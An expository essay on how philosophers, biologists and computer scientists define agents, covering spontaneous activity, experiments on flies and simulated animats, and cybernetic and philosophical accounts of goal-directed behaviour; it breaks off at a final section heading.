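# Agents defined as spontaneously active, goal-directed systems, with their subagents and swarms

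## What is an agent, and why is it hard to define?

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. A person crossing a road is an agent, and most people would say a cat stalking a bird is one too, but a stone rolling down a hill is not. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists apply the word to things as different as cells, robots and firms, and they have never agreed on what counts as an agent.

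In one family of definitions, an agent is a system that starts its own activity and has a program, evolved or designed, that directs its actions towards goals. The system must be distinguishable from its surroundings and do more than move when something pushes it. Its goals can be states to reach or values to maintain. "Program" is used broadly to mean prearranged information inside the system that steers its behaviour towards an end, so instructions in a genome can count, as can software. These parts of the definition come from separate lines of work in philosophy, theoretical biology, computing and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), and a writer who accepts one part often rejects another.

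### The working vocabulary

A system's state is the full set of facts about it at one moment. A thermostat's state includes the temperature it registers and whether its switch is open or closed. The environment is everything outside the system that affects it or that it affects. Sensing is the environment changing the system's state through a channel such as an eye or a thermometer, and acting is the system changing the environment.

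The usual form of these terms in computing comes from *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence (1995). Russell and Norvig call everything an agent has perceived so far its percept sequence, and describe its behaviour as a mapping from percept sequences to actions. In *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, Roli writes the mapping as f : P* → A, where P* is the set of possible percept histories and A is the set of available actions.

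A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* illustrates the mapping with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The machine perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. A table with a row for every possible history would be infinite, but a program of a few lines can produce the same behavior. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for a chess player would have about 35^100 entries.

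The program inside an agent produces its behaviour, but the goal need not be inside the agent. Russell and Norvig have outside observers set the standard of success, and they note that the agent need not represent its goals at all. People disagree about whether such a goal belongs to the agent.

*Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996), a survey of definitions from the early years of software agents, offers a more mathematical version. A rule T : X → X takes each state of the environment to the next, where X is the set of all possible states. Since the agent is part of the environment, its actions are part of T, which can be split into the agent's updates and those made by everything else. Sensing is a projection of the environment's state at time t, E(t), which is typically a long list of values, onto the values that the agent's sensors return. A thermostat, for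 example, senses only the temperature of a room. The rest of the description consists of the agent's possible actions, its drives (the built-in preferences that move it to act) and the mechanism that selects its next action.

Any definition in these terms has to give some verdict on cases like the following:

- A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom from wherever someone lets it go, as if it were aiming for that spot.
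- A thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms, at a temperature that somebody else chose.
- A payroll program works out the wages when someone runs it, and then stops.
- A bacterium swims towards food by changing how its flagella turn.
- A flock of birds wheels together without a leader.
- An ant colony finds food and builds a nest, though no single ant has the plan.
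- A company signs contracts and pursues profits through employees who are agents already.

### Definitions that admit too much or too little

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. Franklin and Graesser point out that this definition excludes very little. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, then receiving input is sensing, producing output is acting, and every program is an agent, including a payroll program.

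Russell and Norvig treat a calculator's square-root function as an agent, and they call a clock a degenerate agent because it moves its hands but perceives nothing. They describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and do not mean it to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

Other people wanted a narrower class, but they narrowed it in incompatible ways. Franklin and Graesser collected ten definitions, plus a mailing-list FAQ that deliberately gave none. Pattie Maes of MIT added goals. Her agents sense and act autonomously in a complex, dynamic environment, and by doing so realise the goals their designers gave them. Franklin and Graesser were not sure that this excluded the payroll program. A group at Apple required persistence, which excludes subroutines, but also defined an agent as a "software entity", which excludes robots and animals. José Brustoloni, by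 contrast, required action in the real world, which excludes all software. IBM's agents work for a user with some degree of independence, and Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day each month would be independent enough. Michael Coen, also of MIT, defined agents as programs that hold dialogues and negotiate, which seems to share almost nothing with the other definitions.

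One long-lived definition comes from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who required autonomy, an ability to communicate with other agents, timely reactions to the environment, and "pro-activeness", meaning taking the initiative instead of only responding. Pro-activeness comes close to spontaneous activity. The communication requirement seems to reflect what software agents were used for in the 1990s, and a solitary animal might well fail it. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each of these definitions grew out of the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that theirs did too.

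Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term", and its meaning is still unsettled. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) argues that it has become one, citing among other evidence two papers from a single recent conference. One uses the word for language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other uses it for learners that play hide and seek in a simulated world. Bent traces the word in artificial intelligence back to a 1973 paper about "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script", which is nearly the opposite of a spontaneous agent because it waits for its cue.

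### A test for telling agents from programs

Franklin and Graesser start their own definition from two everyday meanings of the word "agent". An agent can be one who acts, or one who acts in someone else's place with permission, as an estate agent does. Since acting in someone's place is still acting, they define the broader meaning. Their autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later.

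A payroll program can be said to sense and act in an environment, since it takes in hours worked and produces payslips. It still does not qualify as an agent, because its output does not normally affect what it senses later. It also lacks persistence, since it runs once and then, in Franklin and Graesser's phrase, "goes into a coma" until the next call. A spell checker run over a finished document fails in the same way, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify. Both spell checkers do the same task, so the task cannot be what makes something an agent.

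A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. It continuously senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes its next reading, and its agenda is to maintain a set temperature. Franklin and Graesser accept this result and place the thermostat at the bottom of their scale, with humans near the top. A bacterium also qualifies. Under this definition, a system is an agent only relative to some environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.

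The marble is a less clear case than it looks. The slope pushes it, its movement changes which part of the slope it meets next, and this continues over time. The marble is excluded only if we refuse to call the push "sensing" or to say that a marble has an agenda, and Franklin and Graesser leave both terms to intuition.

Franklin and Graesser also interpret "agenda" very broadly. It can consist of drives that evolved in animals or goals that another agent designed in, which makes their definition the closest in the survey to the one about evolved or designed programs. Their extreme example is an imaginary agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells him. Because this drive leads him both to consult George and to obey him, he counts as acting autonomously on his own agenda, though they concede that he is a borderline case. They also count systems that only react as agents, so their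 definition does not quite require an agent to initiate action.

Other definitions set different minimum requirements, and they disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. In *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*, Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin (2024) distinguish weak autonomous agency, which requires only control over one's own state, reactivity and persistence, from strong agency, which also requires goals and pro-activity. Bent requires a measurable effect on the environment, a stored representation of it that lasts between interactions, and goals pursued through multi-step planning. This excludes purely reactive systems and would also exclude a simple thermostat. Roli, by contrast, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots, without comment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires at least five elements: standing intent, perception of the situation, appraisal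 of what is significant in it, selection under constraints, and feedback with revision. A system that lacks any of these is not an agent in the paper's sense, however capable it may be.

### What the definitions have in common

Adding requirements to a definition of "agent" does not help much if they are as obscure as the word itself. *Agents*, an entry on John Sowa's website, defines an agent as an animate entity capable of doing something on purpose, then concedes that "animate", "capable", "doing" and "purpose" are just as problematic. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde make the same complaint about the literature, including Franklin and Graesser. They argue that most definitions use "sensing", "action" or "goal" without defining them, and that a definition of agency should not presuppose action.

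To address this, they look for a description that nobody would dispute. Across the definitions they find "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in a particular environment. From this they draw three conditions. The first is individuality, which means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings without needing an observer to define the boundary. The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system modulates its interaction with the environment more than the environment does. The third is normativity, which means that the system regulates that interaction by some norm of its own, so its actions can succeed or fail. They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient, and they test them on five cases.

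| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming up a food gradient | yes | yes | yes | yes |

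When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by its own standards, but it comes from the mother's activity. A tremor, by contrast, is a movement that comes from the person but serves none of their norms.

The definition in terms of spontaneity, goals and program only partly matches these conditions. Spontaneity corresponds roughly to interactional asymmetry, and goals to normativity. Individuality is assumed in the word "system", which presupposes that one can already tell where the agent ends. That assumption is harmless for a bacterium but much less so for a flock. The program has no counterpart among the conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues derive norms from what a system needs to keep itself going, and on their view a goal that a designer wrote into a machine is a poor substitute. The thermostat, which passed Franklin and Graesser's test alongside the bacterium,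 would therefore fail this one, because its makers settled its boundary and its owner sets its temperature.

Much later work starts from the same three conditions. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) uses them to explain how an act differs from an event with purely mechanical causes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues list adaptivity as a separate, fourth condition, and argue that whether a system meets any of the four depends on choices an observer has to make first.

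### What a definition is for

Some of the disagreement arises because people want different things from a definition. Russell and Norvig want a useful description. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* grants that one can view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when someone enters two plus two, but viewing it this way doesn't help anyone understand calculators. By that standard, calling the payroll program an agent is more pointless than wrong.

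Bent wants a definition that separates agents from other systems. Researchers who test "agents" need to know which systems to include so that they can compare results, and people who write policy about agents need to know what the term covers. This requires a sharp boundary, which Franklin and Graesser doubt anyone can draw. They think only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and they offered their own definition "knowing full well that it must fail around the edges". They seem right about this, but a definition with fuzzy edges can still classify a clear case, such as a payroll program, correctly.

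Barandiaran and colleagues want to explain agency by finding what kind of internal organisation would produce all three of their conditions at once, and they expect to revise their answer in light of new models and experiments. This is the most ambitious use of the concept and the easiest to attack. *Biological agency*, a paper criticising the idea that evolutionary biologists should study the agency of organisms, takes agency to be a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that every organism has. It rejects the claim that physiological and developmental mechanisms, or adaptation by natural selection, cannot explain that capacity. If the criticism holds, a biologist can still correctly call the bacterium an agent, but its chemistry and ancestry will explain why it swims towards food.

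## What makes activity spontaneous?

A bacterium swimming towards food and one drifting in a current both move, but only the swimmer seems to be doing something by itself. The condition of interactional asymmetry is meant to capture that difference. Before defining it, Barandiaran and colleagues consider two simpler ideas that fail in ordinary cases: that an agent supplies the energy for what happens, and that the changes begin in the agent.

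### Energy, influence and control

The energy idea, which comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman among others, is that an agent gathers energy and channels it into work that keeps its own processes going. A cell does this when it uses reactions that release energy to drive reactions that need it, which lets it pump ions out through its membrane. When water floods into the cell until it bursts, the cell does no work. This account fits most people's intuitions, and cyberneticists relied on the same idea in 1943 when they distinguished active from passive behaviour.

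A gliding bird doesn't fit the idea that spontaneous activity is powered mainly by the agent's own energy. It is flying towards a target, but the wind supplies most of the energy and the bird contributes only slight movements of its wings. One could argue that these movements cause the flight, since they use the bird's energy, but something other than their tiny share of the total would have to make them the cause.

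The other idea is statistical. If changes inside a system regularly come before changes in its surroundings and help to predict them, then the system is the source of what happens. Researchers have several ways to measure this influence, but most tend to assume that the underlying statistics stay constant and that the system is only weakly nonlinear, which may not be true of many agents. Barandiaran and colleagues compare a person diving off a cliff with a person falling off it. Gravity and air resistance determine both bodies' motion for almost the whole descent. The two cases differ in a split second at the edge, which a statistical measure would probably miss without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

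They settle on a weaker requirement, which is that an agent modulates its coupling with the environment. They write it as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. The first two equations describe how each changes depending on both, and they are symmetrical, so they don't distinguish the agent from its environment. Q stands for the conditions under which the two interact, such as whether there is rock under the diver's feet. The third equation adds the asymmetry: over some period T, the agent's state changes p, the part of those conditions that is within its reach. The diver's muscles take him from standing on rock to falling freely, so the dive is his action even though gravity pulls him down. The same muscle movements in the middle of a field would produce a small hop, so what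 counts as the action depends on the circumstances as well as the agent. The gliding bird also meets this condition, because the angle of its wings changes how the wind affects it. An agent doesn't have to change the conditions all the time, and in the extreme case it may only be able to break off an interaction.

Parkinson's tremor also passes, because the person supplies both the energy and the dynamics of the movement. Only the norm condition excludes it. This is slightly awkward, since Barandiaran and colleagues also write that an agent is driven by itself as a whole and not by an isolated mechanism inside it, and a tremor looks like the work of such a mechanism. On either reading, a movement can come from inside a system without being something the system does.

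The third equation identifies which system operates the controls, but not what prompts the system to operate them. The change in p depends on S, but S itself depends on E. For example, a thermostat changes how the room and the heating interact when its switch closes, and its switch closes because the room has cooled.

### When a program starts itself

In software, it is often easy to tell what prompts a unit to act, because someone wrote the instruction. In *Go to the Ant*, Parunak (1997) describes the history of programming as a gradual transfer of control into smaller units. For each style of programming, he asks three questions about whether the unit or something outside it has control.

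| | Single large program | Structured programming | Object-oriented programming | Agent-oriented programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does a unit behave? (its code) | outside | unit | unit | unit |
| What does it do when it runs? (its state) | outside | outside | unit | unit |
| When does it run? | outside | outside, by a call | outside, by a message | unit, by its own rules and goals |

A software agent has its own thread of control, so it can run without anything invoking it. Parunak calls it an "active object with initiative". A subroutine in a structured program has its own code, but it needs data from elsewhere and runs only when another part of the program calls it. An object keeps its own data but still runs only when it receives a message.

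Wooldridge and Jennings's pro-activeness requires more than this, because the initiative must serve a goal. They treat autonomy as a separate property, meaning that an agent operates without direct intervention and has some control over its own state. Parunak's entry "rules and goals" covers activity with or without a goal, since a unit could follow the rule "run at six o'clock" without having one.

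Suppose a clerk opens a payroll program on the last Friday of every month and clicks a button to run it. In Parunak's terms, someone outside the program decides when it runs. The company then installs a version that stays on in the background, checks the date, and starts the calculation itself at six in the morning on the last Friday.

Whether the new version is spontaneous depends partly on where the timer is. If the operating system keeps the timetable and launches the program, something outside the program still calls it, whereas if the timer is part of the program, the program starts itself. The staff get paid at the same moment in both cases, and the timing instruction could be much the same, so the answer depends on where we draw the program's boundary.

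If the timer is inside the program, the program runs without any outside call, which is all that Parunak's definition of an agent's process requires. It arguably also modulates its coupling with the office, since it goes from ignoring the staff's records to reading them. But an alarm clock does about as much. Parunak also gives the environment a process, which changes the environment whether or not any agent acts on it. Running by itself therefore can't distinguish an agent from its surroundings. In his model, the distinction comes from the agent's boundary, which inputs and outputs cross.

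The timer doesn't make the payroll program pro-active either. The program would start at six o'clock even if half the timesheets were missing. A third version might detect the missing timesheets on Wednesday, email the people who haven't submitted them, and run a day early because Friday is a public holiday. This version takes the initiative to get everyone paid, and it uses more information about its surroundings than the timed version does. So the timer makes the program spontaneous in a weak sense, enough to distinguish it from a subroutine, but a system doesn't become more of an agent simply by depending less on its surroundings.

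### Flies with nothing to react to

Because an animal has no source code in which to look for a timer, biologists hold its surroundings constant and see whether its behaviour still varies. *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (Maye, Hsieh and colleagues, 2007) describes such an experiment with fruit flies. The researchers glued each fly to a small copper hook and attached it to a meter at the centre of a drum 58 millimetres across, lit evenly from behind. The fly could beat its wings but couldn't go anywhere, and the meter recorded how hard it was trying to turn left or right.

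Three groups of 13 flies were tested, and each fly flew for 30 minutes. One group saw a blank white drum, and nothing a fly did changed what it saw. Flies in the other two groups could rotate the drum by trying to turn. One of these groups saw a single black stripe, which flies are known to react to, and the other saw a uniform pattern of dashes. Maye and colleagues measured the intervals between sudden bursts of turning, which correspond to the sharp turns flies make in free flight.

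The flies in the blank drum kept turning. What Maye and colleagues wanted to know was whether this was only noise, as it would be if a brain were a machine for converting inputs into outputs with some random error added. They call this the "robot hypothesis", and they compared the flies with increasingly complicated kinds of noise:

- The simplest was a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. The flies had too many long intervals to match it.
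- A Cox process, whose rate itself fluctuates at random, did produce a similar spread of intervals. But such a process has no memory, so shuffling its intervals should make no difference. Shuffling the flies' intervals destroyed a pattern in them.
- A cascade of random processes, each driving the next through a nonlinear filter, came closer. Its intervals still had weaker long-range correlations than those of the flies in the blank drum.

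Finally, Maye and colleagues used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models forecast better than linear ones, slightly for the intervals and more clearly for the raw turning force. They concluded that noise could not be the only source of the variation. They also concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a largely deterministic mechanism so unstable that tiny differences in its state grow into different behaviour.

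The modest part of this conclusion, that the explanation for the turns lies in the fly, seems secure. Surroundings that stay the same can't explain why a fly turned at one moment and not at another. The explanation would still lie in the fly even if the turns were pure noise in its neurons. The existence of an initiator is a bolder inference, from the pattern of the turns to a mechanism that nobody had located. When Maye and colleagues simulated such a mechanism with three linked nonlinear generators, they could tune it to resemble a fly's turning or to show the nonlinear signature, but not both at once. They took this as evidence that the flies' nonlinearity was more than a general property of nerve cells, but it also means that they had no working model of the initiator.

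A blank drum is also an unusual environment for a fly. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) released 88 hungry flies one at a time into an arena two metres wide with a red and green checkerboard on its wall. They analysed 6,613 sharp turns from about 80 minutes of flight. After dividing the possible positions and headings into 720 cells, they found a single visual feature that predicted the rates of left and right turns in 93% of them. The exceptions were cells where a fly was close to the wall and heading straight at it. They estimated that the visual stimulus drove roughly 90% of turns where it was strongest, and concluded that comparatively few turns in free flight are spontaneous.

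These results conflict less than they appear to. A fly can start turns when it has nothing to react to and still react to a wall most of the time when there is one. The 93% figure also describes how often flies turn, not how predictable each turn is. In the middle of the arena, the model correctly gives left and right turns equal chances, so it can't predict the direction of the next turn better than a coin toss. What a fly sees may therefore determine how likely it is to turn, while something inside it determines when it does.

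### How much of an action comes from within?

An action may be caused partly by the agent and partly by its surroundings. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) tried to measure each share in simulated agents small enough that every cause could be traced. Each agent, or "animat", had a brain of at most eight nodes that were either on or off: up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes in between. It moved left or right along the bottom of a grid, catching falling blocks of some sizes and avoiding others.

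The animats evolved under three conditions. In the baseline, they had two sensors and had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. In the second condition, they had the same task but only one sensor. In the hard task, they had two sensors and had to catch blocks one or four units wide and avoid blocks two or three units wide. For each condition, Juel and colleagues evolved 50 separate populations of 100 animats over 30,000 generations.

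To find the cause of a motor's state, they compared all the sets of sensors and hidden nodes that could have produced it one step earlier. In simplified form, the strength of a candidate cause is

α = min_Ψ log₂ [ p(x_{t−1} | y_t) / Ψ(p(x_{t−1} | y_t)) ]

Here y_t is the state of the motor, x_{t−1} is the earlier state of the candidate nodes, and Ψ is a way of dividing the two into parts. The formula measures how much information the motor's state carries about the candidate as a whole, beyond what the parts carry separately. The candidate with the highest α is the actual cause. In one example, a motor was off because a sensor and a hidden node had both been on, and this cause had a strength of 1.415 bits. Juel and colleagues divide the strength equally among the nodes, so the hidden node's share, about 0.71 bits, came from within the agent. They then traced the causes of those causes back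 up to 15 steps, or until only sensors remained.

Hidden nodes made up a larger share of the causes in animats with one sensor than in baseline animats, presumably because the one-sensor animats had to remember what they couldn't see. This comparison uses only the 11 of 50 one-sensor populations that got at least 80% of trials right. The hard task led to longer and more complex causal chains than the baseline, but hidden nodes made up no larger a share of the causes.

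This measure usefully puts spontaneity on a scale, and it can give different scores for the same movement by the same animat at different times. But it gives higher scores to systems with poor senses. A payroll program that consulted only its own timer would presumably get a nearly perfect score. Someone must also decide in advance which nodes belong to the agent, and Juel and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers still dispute whether the cause of a cause is also a cause of the final effect. Information theory offers related measures of how independent a system is of its environment.

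### The objection from determinism

Every animat in the experiment was deterministic, so each of its states followed from earlier states and inputs. With a long enough record, one could trace the causes of its behavior to things outside it: the inputs it received and the mutations and selection that built it. A deterministic system therefore seems never to start anything. A random event inside the system would break this chain of causes, but a system that moves because of such an event seems to have no more control over its movement than over a coin toss.

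*Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) rejects this dilemma. Brembs, one of the researchers behind the tethered-fly experiment, quotes David Hume's view that there is nothing between chance and necessity, and replies that evolution and brains both combine the two. Predictable animals are more likely to get eaten. The tentacled snake, for example, startles a fish on one side so that the fish's escape reflex carries it into the snake's mouth. A cockroach, by contrast, flees from a puff of air at an angle that a predator can't predict.

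Animals can also adjust how variable their behaviour is. A tethered fly normally turns left and right about equally often, but if a heat beam comes on whenever it turns left, it learns to stop turning left. Brembs argues that brains amplify or damp small fluctuations as needed, so a random event can contribute to behaviour that the animal controls.

This is a good answer to the charge that randomness excludes control, because a system can use a random input as a poker player can use a coin toss to decide when to bluff. It is a weaker answer to the other half of the dilemma, that a deterministic system starts nothing. The mechanism that adjusts the variability has causes of its own, so someone who holds this view will say that the mechanism starts nothing either.

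Others deny that spontaneity needs any randomness. A 2013 robotics paper, *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, calls a system self-determined if it follows only its own internal laws. It reports that a fully deterministic mechanism can produce varied behaviour whose source an observer can't decipher. Censi and colleagues similarly note that the software that generates "random" numbers is deterministic but looks random to anyone who can't see its internal state. But unpredictability alone proves little, since a double pendulum is also deterministic and very hard to predict, and nobody thinks it has a goal.

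Some theorists therefore look to the organisation of living things. According to *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), an organism needs its environment but doesn't merely react to it, because its future states depend on an organisation that it maintains by constraining itself. In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), Potter and Mitchell aim to show that the whole organism, not only its parts, can be a cause. Their eight criteria for this include activity that arises within the system and indeterminacy at the lowest physical level, which the robotics paper does without.

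A definition of "agent" may not need to settle the dispute over determinism. If determinism is true, it applies to both stones and bacteria, so it can't be the difference between them. They differ in how much their present state, rather than external forces, explains their next movement. On this view, saying that a fly started a turn means that the turn depended on the fly's internal state, which can be true even if earlier events caused that state.

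*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, from January 2026, starts from a regress. Muscles move because motor neurons fire, the neurons fire because of activity in the motor cortex, and no earlier point in the brain is obviously where the act begins. The paper looks for the beginning in a higher level of description that has its own laws.

There is a standard difficulty with this. Let x be the detailed physical state of a system and X a higher-level property that x fixes completely, so that X = b(x). If X appears in the law that governs x, we can replace it with b(x), and what remains is a law about x alone. X then makes no difference of its own. The paper accepts this argument for any single property of this kind, and avoids it by adding a list of symbols, c, that determines how several such properties combine into equations. Leaving out some terms for inputs and other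 variables, the model is

x_{t+1} = p(x_t, ε(c_t))

c_{T+1} = P(c_T, w_T)

The error ε(c) measures how far the system is from satisfying the equations that c currently specifies, and w stands for other variables outside x. For example, c might specify that two neural networks, X and Y, must give the same result when applied in either order, so that XY = YX. The lower level adjusts the networks until XY and YX are equal, then settles. When the law P replaces the equation, an error appears and the system starts moving again. The paper locates the beginning of an act in that replacement and identifies P with the role of the "I". Barandiaran and colleagues place an asymmetry between agent and environment, which the paper moves inside the agent, between a level that sets targets and a level that pursues them.

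The model shows that a physical system can have a part that changes its targets independently of the part that carries them out. This may not end the regress. The list c must be stored physically, and if we include that storage in the description, the two laws form one law for the whole system. P also uses earlier values of c and w, so each change of target depends on what came before, just as each muscle movement does.

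A heating system whose timer moves the thermostat from 16 degrees to 20 every morning has a similar structure, in which one part changes the target and another reduces the error. The paper rejects fixed physical quantities as targets on the grounds that a system can't determine their scale by itself, so it would probably exclude the heating system. But that objection is about where the targets come from, and the paper says it is "not yet fully clear" how a system could determine meaningful goals internally.

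## What makes behaviour goal-directed?

A fly turning in a blank drum is active, but an observer couldn't tell where it is trying to go. Having a goal is a further property beyond being active, and a single movement rarely reveals it. For example, a stone that falls on a beetle and a bird that dives at one both end up at the beetle, but only the bird was aiming for it.

During the Second World War this became partly an engineering problem. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. That work led to the founding essay of cybernetics, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose in a way that would cover machines as well as animals.

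### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues ignore what an object is made of and look only at its inputs and outputs. They define behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. They classify it with four questions, moving to the next only after a "yes".

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its output? | active | passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
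| Can we interpret the behaviour as directed at a goal? | purposeful: a homing torpedo | purposeless: a clock, a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | feedback, or "teleological" | non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object anticipate where its goal will be? | predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

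A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else, as when a torpedo hits a ship. A clock's behaviour is not goal-directed, because although its maker had a purpose, its movement does not tend towards any final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that it is vague to ask whether we can interpret behaviour as directed at a goal, but they defend the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses to drink, and the muscle contractions follow automatically.

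Feedback means that some of a system's output returns to it as input. In an amplifier the feedback is positive, so it adds to the signal. In a torpedo it is negative. The error is the distance between where the torpedo is heading and where the target is, and it controls the steering so as to reduce that distance.

Negative feedback can go wrong if the correction is too strong. Suppose a torpedo is heading 10 degrees to the left of its target and turns right by two and a half times the error. It is now 15 degrees off on the other side, so it turns back by 37.5 degrees and is 22.5 degrees off. The swings grow until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a very similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients seem normal at rest, but when they carry a glass to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers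 suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

Predictions can be ranked by order, according to how many paths have to be predicted. A cat that runs to where a mouse is going to be makes a first-order prediction, because it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to predict the stone's path as well as the target's. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that mammals other than humans might manage only low orders of prediction.

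This account answers the old objection that goals can't explain behaviour because they lie in the future and so can't cause anything now. The torpedo turns because of its present error, and it would turn the same way even if it never reached the ship.

The essay is less clear about whether purpose needs feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues treat the snake's strike as purposeful without feedback, since it is too fast for the snake to correct, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that a signal from the goal must start any purposeful behaviour but needs to keep correcting it only if the behaviour is teleological. This fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not another of the essay's examples, a machine that someone has set to hit a light although it can't detect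 light, because only the person who aimed the machine connects it to its goal.

### Missing goals and multiple goals

Some early criticism concerned wording. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a motionless object counts as behaving under the 1943 definition if the things around it move, and that the essay never defines "correlation".

A more serious problem is that a goal may not exist. A cat may crouch at a mousehole after the mouse has gone. The cat is surely after a mouse, but there is no mouse to send it signals, and no final condition in which the cat stands in some relation to one. Tugby, in *Teleology*, traces the problem to Taylor in 1950 and to later work by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, among others, and adds the example of scientists searching for an element they have no hope of discovering. A homing missile that chases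 a decoy is an easier case, because its real target exists.

The other problem is that one movement can fit many goals. The cat might be waiting for a mouse, resting, or guarding a spot it likes. Tugby describes a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. He could have wanted milk, play, or a cuddle, and since nobody came, what happened next doesn't settle which. If goals consist only of behaviour, there is no fact about which one he wanted. Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's behaviour fits the goal of getting close to a loud noise as well as it fits the goal of sinking a ship.

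### Persistence and plasticity

One way to answer these objections is to judge a system by how it behaves across a range of situations, rather than by single movements. Several philosophers and biologists developed this criterion from the 1940s onwards. A system's behaviour is persistent if the system gets back on course after a disturbance, and plastic if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes.

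Mammals, for example, keep their blood at about 90% water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the blood is near 90% water again, a kind of correction that neither the stone nor the clock makes.

In his 1950 book on the theory of biology, Gerd Sommerhoff called the relation underlying goal-directed behaviour "directive correlation". Roughly, a system's actions and events in its surroundings are matched so that together they lead to the goal, and if the surroundings had been different, the system would have acted differently and the goal would still have followed. A bird flying towards a moth meets this condition if it would have swerved had the moth swerved, but not if it just happens to be flying in that direction.

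The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a more formal version in 1961, which Tugby sets out. A system S has a goal state G and parts A, B and C. When the parts are in states x, y and z, the state of the whole is (A_x, B_y, C_z). Nagel calls a change in one part, say A from x to x′, a primary variation if it would by itself take S out of G. S is goal-directed towards G if the other parts then change so that the new combination, (A_x′, B_y′, C_z′), keeps S in G or brings it back. A further variable can stand for the environment. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, because some systems can compensate for a wider range of primary variations than others.

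This criterion doesn't refer to wants or intentions, and anyone can test for goal-directedness by disturbing the system and watching. The criterion also distinguishes goals from programs. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, describes how Nagel rejected the biologist Ernst Mayr's appeal to a program because a program can control a process without making it goal-directed, as in a knee-jerk reflex, which doesn't persist.

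The criterion can handle the cat at the empty mousehole if we apply it to what the cat would do. If a mouse came out, the cat would pounce left or right, depending on which side the mouse was on. The same approach helps with multiple goals, because someone can offer the baby milk and see whether he stops crying.

Defining a goal by what an agent would do if an obstacle were removed doesn't always give the right answer. In an example of Scheffler's, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, seemingly to get out. Suppose it is freezing outside. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay. It wanted to get out until that moment, yet it is false that it would have left if the door opened. We could say that the dog would leave if its goal didn't change, but then the definition of a goal contains the word "goal". Adding "in ideal conditions" is circular too, because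 the ideal conditions are just the ones in which nothing changes or blocks the dog's goal.

Some philosophers respond that the system contains a representation of its goal. In a thermostat, this could be the position of the dial. We could then identify the thermostat's goal even when the room stayed cold, but many people will deny that a thermostat represents anything to itself. The circularity is a serious difficulty for Nagel, who wanted to replace talk of goals with talk of mechanisms. It matters less to someone who only wants to find out which systems have goals, since a test can be reliable without being a definition.

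### The marble in the bowl

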